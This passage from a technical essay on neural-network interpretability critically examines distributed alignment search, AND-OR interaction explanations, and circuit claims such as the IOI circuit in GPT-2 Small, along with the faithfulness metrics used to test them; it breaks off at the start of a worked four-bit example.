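| Intermediate variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
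|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The hypotheses differ more clearly in the last column, where the two models that check limits gain 36 to 40 points over a random rotation and the other two gain only 10 to 12. All of these figures are the best over many layers and word positions, so they make every hypothesis look somewhat better than it should.

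The tests on new prompts are more convincing. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the first model with the range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, then used it unchanged for $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. For the model that checks both limits, the IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". They also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. Its IIA reached up to 0.69, about the score from always guessing the most common answer (0.66), but fell to 0 on all of these checks. Without the new prompts, the random model's 0.69 would have looked almost as good as the scores for the two weaker hypotheses.

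A low score is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues note, the search may miss variables that the network stores in a highly non-linear way, and it can only test the high-level models someone has thought of.

Alpaca is small by today's standards, and more recent work has made the method more efficient and more general. A full rotation of one Alpaca layer has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) learns only the directions that hold the variable, which for 64 directions in a layer of that width would mean about 262,000 numbers. The paper applies this to Llama, a family of language models, and concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts (such as the days of the week). *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how language models keep track of pronouns, and notes that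 the standard version still has the drawback of requiring a manual search over the number of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* allows any learnable invertible function in place of the rotation, which could in principle find the non-linear variables that Boundless DAS may miss.

According to Lorenz and Tull, the swap in rotated coordinates first appeared without a derivation or a definition of the kind of abstraction it tests. They provide a definition in which the learned change of coordinates is followed by an ordinary interchange intervention.

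## How to judge an explanation built from input interactions

An interaction explanation covers only what the network outputs when parts of the input are masked, so interchange interventions on hidden units can't test it. With enough terms, its formula gives the right output for every masked input. A test can measure how many terms the formula needs and show whether the same terms reappear on other inputs and in other networks.

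### AND and OR interactions

Let N be the set of input variables, such as ten phrases in a prompt. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the network's output when the variables in S keep their original values and each of the others takes a baseline value. Zhang's group usually uses the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the output, where p is the probability of the correct class or of the next word the model predicts.

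The AND interaction of S is

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where |S|, the number of variables in S, is the order of the interaction. The alternating signs remove whatever the smaller subsets already contribute, so I(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all the variables in S are present together. The formula comes from game theory, where it is known as the Harsanyi dividend.

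Suppose the input has two words, and the output is 0 with neither word present, 1 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 5 with both. Then

- I(∅) = 0
- I({1}) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I({2}) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I({1,2}) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3

Each word adds 1 by itself, and the pair adds another 3. The Shapley value, a widely used importance score for single inputs, does not show this interaction. Li and Zhang (2023) point out in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* that it divides each interaction equally among its members. Both words get 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, the same scores they would get if each added 2.5 and they did not interact.

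An OR interaction contributes its weight when at least one of its variables is present. Li and Zhang's example is a film review with the words "boring and disappointing", in which either word is enough to make the review negative. If a network's output consists only of OR interactions, their weights are

I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T)

for every non-empty S, where N∖T means all the variables except those in T. OR terms keep explanations short. A network that responds to any one of ten words needs a single OR term, but it would need 1,023 AND terms.

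The AND-OR logical model combines the two. For a masked state x′, it predicts

h(x′) = the sum of I_and(S) over all sets S that are fully present in x′ + the sum of I_or(S) over all sets S with at least one variable present in x′.

Li and Zhang show that there is exactly one way to write a network's outputs with AND terms alone, and exactly one way with OR terms alone. In the two-word example, the OR version has a weight of 4 for each word and −3 for the pair. With both kinds of term, more than one set of weights fits, because ten variables give about 2,048 weights but only 1,024 outputs to match. Zhang's group therefore chooses the weights whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which tends to set most of them to zero.

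This rule doesn't always single out one explanation either. The AND weights 1, 1 and 3 add up to 5, but an OR term of weight 1 and an AND term of weight 4 for the pair also add up to 5 and reproduce all four outputs. The outputs therefore don't show whether each word makes its own contribution or either word can trigger a shared one.

### The explanation as a causal model

The general score for approximate abstraction also works for interaction explanations. Geiger and colleagues set it up for LIME by giving equal weight to every input in a neighbourhood of the original and taking the mean distance between the two models' outputs. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, also describes LIME as an approximation of local causal fidelity. Geiger and colleagues don't cover interactions, but extending their treatment to include them takes only a few changes.

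| Part of the test | LIME | Interaction explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | inputs close to the original | all 2ⁿ masked states of the original |
| Translation of inputs | none needed | original value becomes "present", baseline value becomes "masked", anything else is undefined |
| Hidden units | all dropped | all dropped |
| Similarity | distance between outputs | distance between outputs |
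| Summary | mean | largest error, or R² |

For images, "input" is a slightly loose term, because Zhang and colleagues mask the activations of an early layer rather than pixels. They divide these activations into a grid of 25 blocks, pick the ten with the largest average activation, and replace those with a baseline vector. In causal terms, these are interventions on hidden units, so the explanation starts from that layer rather than from the picture. The other 15 blocks stay visible in every masked state, so the explanation describes how the ten blocks interact while the rest of the image stays as it is.

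### Why the full formula always fits

Zhang's group calls the fit on all masked states "universal matching" and presents it as a theorem about neural networks. For AND terms, the proof in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* is short. In the sum of I(T) over every subset T of S, each output v(L) appears once for every T that contains L and lies within S. Its sign is plus if T has an even number of variables outside L and minus if it has an odd number. For every L other than S, the plus and minus signs are equal in number, so those outputs cancel and only v(S) remains.

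In the two-word example, v({1}) enters I({1}) with a plus sign and I({1,2}) with a minus sign, so whatever its value, it cancels out of the total when both words are present. The proof uses no fact about the network, so even if we assigned a random number to each of a sentence's 1,024 masked states, we could find AND weights that reproduce all the numbers exactly.

Universal matching is therefore an algebraic identity. It holds for trained networks, untrained networks and lists of random numbers, so it can't be evidence that a network computes with interactions. Zhang and colleagues still give it as one of two reasons for calling their explanations faithful. Their other reason, that a few interactions are enough, is an empirical claim that could have turned out false.

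In practice, they allow a small error and look for the weights with the smallest total that satisfy

|h(x′) − v(x′)| ≤ ε for every masked state x′.

The error bound ε is set to 2% of the average difference between a network's output on an unmasked input and its output on a fully masked one. This bound is stricter than an average such as IIA because the error must stay within ε on every masked state, whereas an explanation with an IIA of 0.98 could fail on every swap of some rare kind.

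However, the bound applies only to the masked states of one input. An explanation of the sentence about Mary and John covers that sentence with various phrases blanked out. It makes no prediction for the same sentence with "Susan" in place of "Mary", because "Susan" is neither the original value nor the baseline. A different sentence needs its own explanation with newly fitted weights.

The bound also applies only to the full set of fitted weights. When Zhang and colleagues keep only the 100 strongest weights, they report R², which is an average over masked states. If R² is 0.997 for an input with 1,024 masked states, all the remaining error could be in a single state, where the formula would be wrong by about 1.75 standard deviations of the network's outputs.

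### How few terms are enough

Zhang and colleagues measured sparsity on three kinds of network. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. They tested language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 100 sentences about subjects such as public health and monetary policy. They tested PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes, on 100 motorbike shapes. Each input had ten variables, except the motorbikes, which had nine.

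The average number of salient interactions, meaning those with more than a negligible effect, ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the network. The fitting method favours sparse solutions, but that can't explain numbers this low. With 1,024 outputs to match, the method guarantees only that some optimal solution has at most 1,024 non-zero weights. The number of interactions also stayed fairly stable as the models got larger, so sparsity doesn't seem limited to small networks.

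The exact number of salient interactions depends on the cutoff. In the transfer experiments, Zhang and colleagues call an interaction salient if its weight exceeds ε. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) sets the cutoff at 5% of the strongest weight in the same input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* gives a typical range of 50 to 150 salient interactions.

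The R² of 0.997 (± 0.002 across models) comes from the 100 strongest interactions plus one constant per input, which corrects for the average effect of the weaker terms. So 101 numbers approximate 1,024 outputs. But R² doesn't measure how much of the fit comes from interactions. In the two-word example, the best formula without any interaction is −0.75, plus 2.5 for each word present. Its R² is 0.85, even though it leaves out the largest term in the explanation. The 0.997 would be more informative alongside the R² of the best additive formula for the same networks.

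*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence on both points. It explains language models with XOR terms, each of which depends on whether the number of present variables in a set is odd or even. Kang and colleagues fit a formula on some masked states and score it on 10,000 random test masks per input, whereas Zhang and colleagues fit and score on the same states. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, the formulas with interactions reconstructed outputs up to 20% better than methods that score words or sentences individually. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, the single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores and do not capture the double negative.

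Kang and colleagues also find that few XOR terms matter, and that these usually involve fewer than five variables. *ProxySPEX* (2025) lists further studies with similar results, including one that finds such sparse expansions in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Random outputs would not be this sparse. For 1,024 of them, the 100 largest XOR terms would give an R² of only about 0.43.

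However, a description that is short in one kind of term can be long in another. Describing a network that detects whether an odd number of ten words is present takes two XOR terms (one of them a constant) but 1,023 AND terms. If the network instead detects whether all ten are present, the description takes one AND term but 1,024 XOR terms. A short list of AND and OR terms therefore shows that these terms describe the network's behaviour compactly, but not that the network uses them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation, that their method projects a network's real inference patterns onto the space of interactions, and that the result "is not fully equivalent to the true function".

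### Conditions that lead to sparsity

Zhang and colleagues try to explain why so few interactions matter. They impose two conditions and use the average output over all masked states with exactly k variables present, which they write as v̄⁽ᵏ⁾. In the two-word example, these averages are 0, 1 and 5 for k = 0, 1 and 2.

- Monotonicity: v̄⁽ᵏ⁾ rises with k. On average, the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
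- Smoothness: |v̄⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ − 2v̄⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + v̄⁽ᵏ⁾| ≤ C/n for every k, where C is a constant. The gain from one more variable can't change abruptly.

They first rescale the outputs so that the output for the full input is at most about 1. The averages in the example become 0, 0.2 and 1, which rise as required. The smoothness expression is 1 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.6, so with n = 2 the condition holds if C is at least 1.2. The network that detects an odd number of words violates monotonicity because its averages alternate between 0 and 1.

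The conditions limit the number of interactions because a slow, smooth rise in the averages doesn't leave room for much total weight. If the absolute weights add up to W, and a salient interaction has a weight above ε, there can be at most W/ε salient interactions. The difficulty is that averages can't reveal W. Two pairs of words with weights of +10 and −10 cancel in every average, but both are salient. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the upper bound as

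U = M/(ηε).

M is the smallest total weight compatible with the averages when the weights within each order are summed, and η (eta) is the fraction of the absolute weight that remains after positive and negative weights cancel in those sums. η is measured, not derived from the conditions. Its mean is 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, and it is above 0.1 for 96.6% of language model inputs and 86.9% of image classifier inputs. At η = 0.1, the bound is ten times what it would be without cancellation.

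So the two conditions alone don't prove that interactions are sparse. The proof also needs a value for η, and one can calculate η only after computing the interactions whose number the theorem is supposed to limit. The argument is better read as a partial explanation of an observed regularity than as a guarantee for a network nobody has examined.

The earlier proof by Ren and colleagues needed stronger assumptions. Besides monotonicity, it required that the network have no interactions above some order M, and that masking not reduce confidence too sharply. When masking leaves k′ of k variables present, the average confidence must be at least (k′/k)ᵖ times its previous value, for some constant p. If p is 2, masking half the words must leave at least a quarter of the confidence on average. By limiting the order, Ren and colleagues assume part of what a sceptic would want them to prove. They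 admit that high-order interactions can occur in special cases, but argue that one can then summarise many of them as a single simple effect.

### Whether interactions transfer

In the eyeglasses network from the opening section, the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of an image's salient interactions. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 50 faces divided into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye. For motorbikes in PointNet, the figure was 68.7%.

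These percentages are less striking given the number of simple interactions. Nine parts give 9 single-part terms and 36 pairs, and each pair has an AND and an OR version, for a total of 81 terms. A list of 100 can hold all of them, so it could cover a large share of the salient interactions just because most of those are simple. Comparing it with a list of only these 81 terms would show how much the frequent interactions add.

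Interactions transfer less well between networks. Zhang and colleagues split a set of training images into halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. They call an interaction generalisable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign. Single-variable terms, which involve no interaction between variables, generalised best. More than 70% of their effect was generalisable, compared with only 32.75% at the sixth order. Over all orders, the shares were 42.7% for positive interactions and 31.6% for negative ones, so more than half of the total effect came from interactions that the two networks did not share.

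Two pairs of large language models showed the same pattern, with the most overlap for single words and pairs. The group has known about the problem since at least 2024, when Chen, Lou and colleagues conceded in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that a lack of generalisation made the extracted interactions harder to accept. They set out to extract the interactions that several networks share. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* treats many of the rest as noise. In its experiments, fine-tuning mostly removed high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled.

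### Objections to masking

Interaction weights depend on the baseline value. The small network from the opening section outputs max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1). Suppose both words are present in the input, so X₁ = X₂ = 1. If masking sets a word to 0, the outputs for neither word, one word and both words are 0, 0 and 1, and the AND interaction has a weight of 1. If masking sets a word to 0.5, the outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1. Then I({1,2}) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so the interaction disappears even though the network and the input are the same.

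The problem extends beyond AND and OR terms. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that Shapley methods in general give different explanations depending on how a missing input is defined. Zhang's group replies that the baseline should represent a state of no information, and in some earlier work the group chose the baseline that makes interactions sparsest. *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes this as a way to reduce the bias from poor masking. This may well reduce the bias, but it weakens the evidence for sparsity, because researchers who pick the baseline because it gives few interactions can't then count the small number as an independent discovery.

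Causal abstraction handles the objection more modestly, by treating the baseline as part of the alignment because it is the value that translates to "masked". Two explanations with different baselines are predictions about different interventions, so both can be right. An author has to state the baseline, and a reader can ask whether the conclusion still holds with another reasonable one.

The choice of variables matters just as much. Li and Zhang describe "take", "it" and "easy" as a three-word interaction, because only together do they mean "calm down". Treating the phrase as one variable turns the interaction into a single-variable term, which simplifies the explanation without changing the network. Zhang and colleagues select meaningful phrases by hand, which probably helps keep their explanations short. Every high-level model involves such a choice, so it is no reason to reject the method,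 but a count of salient interactions means little without the list of variables. The variables can also be internal units of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points to a method that calculates Shapley values for neurons or filters, and one could compute interactions between internal units by the same formula.

Computation is a more practical limit. An exact calculation requires running the model on all 2ⁿ masked states of n input variables, which means 1,024 runs for ten variables and more than a million for twenty. When Zhang and colleagues tested their sparsity conditions on image classifiers, they had to merge the 25 blocks into 13, because 25 would have required 33.5 million runs per image.

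*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* replies that faster approximations exist, and cites two algorithms by Kang and colleagues. But they report that the older one, which looks for AND terms directly, fails in practice because AND terms amplify noise. An AND interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs at full weight, so if each output has an independent error of size σ, the interaction has an error of 32σ. An XOR weight averages over the outputs, so its error is σ/32.

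The newer algorithm, SPEX, uses XOR terms for this reason. It chooses the masks so that each measurement combines a whole group of terms. Since most terms are close to zero, a group often contains just one large term, and an error-correcting code (the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel) identifies which one it is. With the paper's settings, an input with 1,000 variables needs roughly 38,000 runs instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This is a good answer to the objection about the number of runs, but only for networks that are sparse in XOR terms. The XOR terms also have to be converted to get the AND and OR terms that Zhang's group reports.

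A faster algorithm can't answer the objection that interactions don't describe the steps between input and output. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), also from Zhang's group, claims that interactions show a network's "detailed inference logic", whereas older methods give only an importance score for each input. Interactions do contain more detail than those scores, but an explanation that leaves out every hidden unit can't distinguish networks that have the same interactions but work differently inside.

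The same paper partly answers this by extracting interactions from intermediate layers and matching those of higher layers with those of lower ones. This could show that the joint effect of "Mary" and "gave" is already present halfway through the network. But it would only describe how a layer depends on the input. Finding out which units in that layer carry the effect, and whether later layers use it, requires intervening on the units themselves.

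## How to judge a circuit hypothesis

Someone who proposes a circuit may be claiming that the named parts are enough to produce the behaviour when everything else is switched off (a sufficiency claim). Or they may be claiming that each part computes a particular variable and that together the parts carry out a particular algorithm (an algorithm claim). The percentage published with a circuit usually measures sufficiency, while the text around it often describes an algorithm, so readers can easily mistake evidence of sufficiency for evidence of the algorithm.

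### Sufficiency as a model with a switch

Geiger and colleagues express a sufficiency claim as a causal model with three variables:

- X is the network's input.
- Z is a switch. It is 0 for the intact network and 1 after a researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit.
- Y is the output. If Z is 0, Y is whatever the network outputs for X. If Z is 1, Y is the behaviour that the circuit should produce.

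Cutting a connection means giving the part at its receiving end a replacement for the real value. The map ω translates this intervention into "set Z to 1".

The Z = 0 case of this model can't fail, because its rule copies the network's output. The exact condition therefore only requires the cut network to produce the stated behaviour for every input that the claim covers. A circuit that contains the whole network meets this requirement for anything the network does reliably, so a sufficiency claim is only interesting if the circuit is small.

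Passing the test gives no evidence about what the circuit's parts represent, because the causal model has no variable for anything inside the circuit. Suppose two researchers pick out the same attention heads as the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. One thinks the heads copy the name that occurs only once, and the other thinks they copy the name that comes first. The test runs the same cut network for both hypotheses, so they get the same score.

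### Algorithm claims

To tell the two ideas apart, we need a high-level variable for each part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt at such an account in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Their task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, with the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They claim that 26 heads do this in three steps: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The main groups of heads correspond to these steps.

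| Heads | Where they act | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | the second "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | the end of the sentence | which name to avoid |
| Name Mover Heads | the end of the sentence | the remaining name, which they copy to the output |

An interchange intervention can test the middle row. The original sentence is the base, and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is the source. The intervention copies the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from the source run into the base run. The repeated name comes first in the source, so if these heads convey only a position, the network should avoid the first name in the base, Mary, and output "John".

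But Wang and colleagues found that the heads convey both the position of the repeated name and the name itself, and that position has the larger effect. After the swap, the position signal counts against Mary and the name signal counts against John. The three steps don't specify which signal should have more influence, so the algorithm needs more detail before this swap can test it. *MIB* adds that detail with a linear model, in which each signal raises the preference for the right name by a fixed amount, or lowers it by the same amount if the signal contradicts the sentence.

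### Path patching

To find out which heads depend on which, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes what a head sends along some of its connections and leaves the others alone. Geiger and colleagues show that this is one interchange intervention nested inside another. A network with four units is enough to see how it works:

- H = X
- K = H
- R = H + K
- Y = H + R

With X = 0, every unit is 0. With X = 1, H and K are 1, R is 2 and Y is 3. If we copy H from a run on 1 into a run on 0, Y rises from 0 to 3, because H affects Y by three routes. Path patching isolates the route from H directly to R and then to Y:

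1. Run the network on 0, but set H to its source value, 1, and freeze K at its base value, 0. R becomes 1 + 0 = 1.
2. Run the network on 0 again with H and K back to normal, and set R to the recorded value, 1. Y becomes 0 + 1 = 1.

This route therefore accounts for 1 of the 3.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They took their replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. They found three heads that directly raise the correct name's score, then four heads that affect where those three attend, and so on.

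A path patch shows that a connection carries something the output depends on. It shows what the connection carries only if the base and source differ in a single high-level variable. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Duplicate Token Heads and a related group, the Induction Heads. Copying in outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position reduced the preference for the right name by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Copying in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. This is good evidence, which a sufficiency score could not have provided, that these heads pass on a position rather than a name.

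### Choices that change the score

There are many ways to switch off the parts of a network outside a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

One choice is whether to replace a unit's value with zero, its average over some set of inputs, or its value on another input (a resampled value). The following table shows how each option affects three imaginary units outside a circuit.

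| Unit's activation | What later units use | Zero | Average | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 4 | its value | error | no error | no error |
| 1 or −1, equally often | its size without the sign | error | error | no error |
| 1 or −1, equally often | its value | error | error | error half the time |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a unit's output, and later units may never have received it. The unit's average output can be just as unusual. For example, a unit that outputs only 1 or −1, equally often, has an average of 0. Of the three methods, only resampling, which uses the unit's output on another input, always supplies a value that the unit really takes. Resampling also leaves a constant output unchanged, so a unit with a constant output that later units depend on would belong in the circuit under zero replacement but not under resampling.

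Miller and colleagues found a case like this in a tiny network compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of the network's connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit because setting it to zero breaks the network. When they tested three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead took the circuit required under resampling as the right answer, and all three methods could then recover it perfectly.

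They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best circuit. For IOI, they recommend using zeros as replacement values if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and averages if it should include only what determines which name. In causal abstraction, the replacement value is part of what "Z = 1" means, so testing two circuits with different values tests two different hypotheses.

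Another choice is whether to replace units (nodes) or connections (edges). In the four-unit network, suppose the circuit consists of the route from H through R to Y. With X = 1 and replacement values from X = 0, switching off K gives R = 1 and Y = 2, or 67% of the original output. But this test leaves in place the direct connection from H to Y, which isn't part of the circuit. If we cut that connection too, Y falls to 1, or 33%. Miller and colleagues sensibly recommend testing a circuit on edges if it is specified as a set of edges.

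A circuit's score also depends on how performance is measured. Most IOI studies use the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose this difference is 4 and 3 on two prompts for the full network, and 7.5 and −0.5 for the circuit. Both average 3.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average logit difference. But it picks the wrong name on the second prompt, so it would score only 50% on a test of whether it picks the same name as the full network.

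Even the order of the arithmetic can change the result. If the full network's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging each pair before dividing gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

### The IOI circuit under re-examination

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, which gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

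Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices. Using resampled values gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when they ignored the word positions the circuit specifies, and rose when they used edges instead of nodes. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The variation that best represents the original hypothesis uses edges at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A circuit that scores above 100% favors the right name more strongly than the full network does, so it must leave out something that weakens this preference.

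The scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such values can occur when the full network's outputs for the two names are nearly equal, because the percentage then has a denominator close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores covered a wide range, so outliers don't explain all of the variation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

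Wang and colleagues had already found reasons to distrust their 87% figure. When they switched off all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backups and without the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct name less likely. Its logit difference differed from the full network's by only 0.1, so by this measure it was better than the circuit they preferred.

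They therefore introduced a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their larger circuit did well when they removed heads at random or one group at a time, and the simpler circuit did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the larger circuit and the full network, nearly as large as the whole logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search, so the only reason completeness gives to prefer the larger circuit is its better performance on the easier tests.

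The sufficiency claim is also less impressive than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues left all the network's MLPs, the layers between its attention layers, running. When they knocked out every MLP except the first, GPT-2 could no longer do the task. So they showed that the 26 heads and all the MLPs are together nearly sufficient.

A prediction about new sentences gives the three-step algorithm some support. If GPT-2 removes repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, the right name, before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Mentioning John again instead gave 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors. However, the algorithm would remove both names here and have nothing to output, whereas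 GPT-2 still favored the right name in about three quarters of cases. Something outside the three steps must contribute, at least in these sentences.

The circuit may also be particular to GPT-2. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier work finding that GPT-2 Small and Medium use the same IOI circuit, while the Pythia models share a different one. They made variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then measured how distinguishable the internal activations of two models' variants were. On their scale, where 1 means indistinguishable, models from the same family averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and models from different families averaged 0.13. These results fit the earlier findings but aren't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the earlier circuits to choose which parts to alter.

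### Results from a shared benchmark

*MIB* fixes many of these choices so that results are comparable. It has separate tracks for finding circuits and for locating variables, which correspond roughly to sufficiency claims and algorithm claims. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Private test sets make it harder to tune a method to the test data.

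In the circuit track, a circuit's score is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(network) − m(empty circuit)),

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the network with everything switched off. A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of f over these sizes and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. *MIB* also includes a network trained to carry out a known IOI circuit. For this network, the score is the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random connection from outside it (AUROC), so 1 is best.

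| Method | CMD, GPT-2 Small on IOI | CMD, Qwen 2.5 on IOI | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge, resampled values | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimated edge effects, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Estimated edge effects, resampled values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Estimated node effects, resampled values | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The estimated effects come from gradients, which take much less compute than patching every edge or node. All the CMD tests used resampled values, which favours circuits that were also found with resampled values. On GPT-2, switching from resampled values to averages during the search raises the CMD from 0.03 to 0.29, and switching from edges to nodes raises it to 0.38.

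Patching each edge gives the lowest CMD on GPT-2, but it does worse than a random ranking on a different network whose circuit is known. A good CMD on one network therefore doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right circuit in another. *MIB* suggests two possible causes of the poor result: the method is so slow that it had to use fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time. Testing parts one at a time can mislead because a part looks unimportant if another can take over, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do.

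CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, because those with less than 2% of the network's connections account for only a fiftieth of the range of sizes. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 2% and were perfect above that would have a CMD of 0.02. CMD is useful for comparing methods, but researchers who propose a circuit with 1% of the connections should report f at that size.

In the variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), the learned rotation described earlier, but its results depended on the task. For simple multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. DAS reached an IIA of 91% to 100% for the position in the best layer of each of three models. For addition, the variable was whether to carry a one, and DAS reached only 35% in the best layer of Gemma 2 and 65%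 in that of Llama 3.1. These models may have no such variable, or they may store it in a non-linear form that DAS can't find.

For IOI, *MIB* tested whether the position signal and the name signal occupy separate features of GPT-2's four S-Inhibition Heads. The score is the mean squared error between the logit difference the linear model predicts after a swap and the one GPT-2 produces. When each signal had to occupy whole heads, the errors were 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS reduced them to 2.20 and 2.08. The signals seem to be at least partly separable, but with a squared error of 2.1, predictions are typically off by about 1.4, which is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 in the original study. *MIB* also fitted the linear model to GPT-2's responses in similar experiments, so even a small error would have been weaker support than a successful prediction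 made in advance.

Testing the two claims separately leaves a gap, because an interchange intervention on one variable leaves the parts outside the explanation running as usual. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026) tested over thirty measures of explanation quality on ten simulated systems, using known correct explanations and deliberately broken versions of them. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, and only if they also intervened on the variables that the explanation leaves out. The paper adds that even a perfect IIA doesn't establish causal abstraction, because it ignores the intermediate variables. The paper's own measure covers both the mapped and the unmapped variables, and can settle on a stable value after as few as 30 interventions. The researchers could write the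 alignment by hand for these idealised systems, but in a language model the alignment is usually the hardest part to find, so it remains to be seen how well the measure works there.

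## A worked comparison on one small network

A function of four bits is small enough for us to run both kinds of test completely. Our example outputs 1 when x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. This is the hierarchical equality task with bits in place of shapes. Except where we name a source, we calculated the figures in this example ourselves, and a reader can check them by hand.

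With bits, the function outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so it doesn't matter which bits we pair. Comparing bit 1 with bit 3 and bit 2 with bit 4 gives the same answer as comparing neighbours on all 16 inputs, so comparing outputs isn't enough to reject a wrong pairing. It is enough with three shapes, where the two pairings disagree on 24 of the 81 inputs. For example, pentagon, pentagon, square, triangle gives False if we pair neighbours and True if we pair the first shape with the third. It is also enough in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), where each object is a vector of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.

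The network has two hidden units and an output:

- U₁₂ = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|
- U₃₄ = 1 − |x₃ − x₄|
- Y = 1 − |U₁₂ − U₃₄|

U₁₂ is 1 when bits 1 and 2 match and 0 when they differ, and U₃₄ does the same for bits 3 and 4. A network would build each absolute value from two ReLU units, but treating each comparison as one unit keeps the example short. On the input 1011, U₁₂ is 0 and U₃₄ is 1, so Y is 0.

### The interactions for 1111

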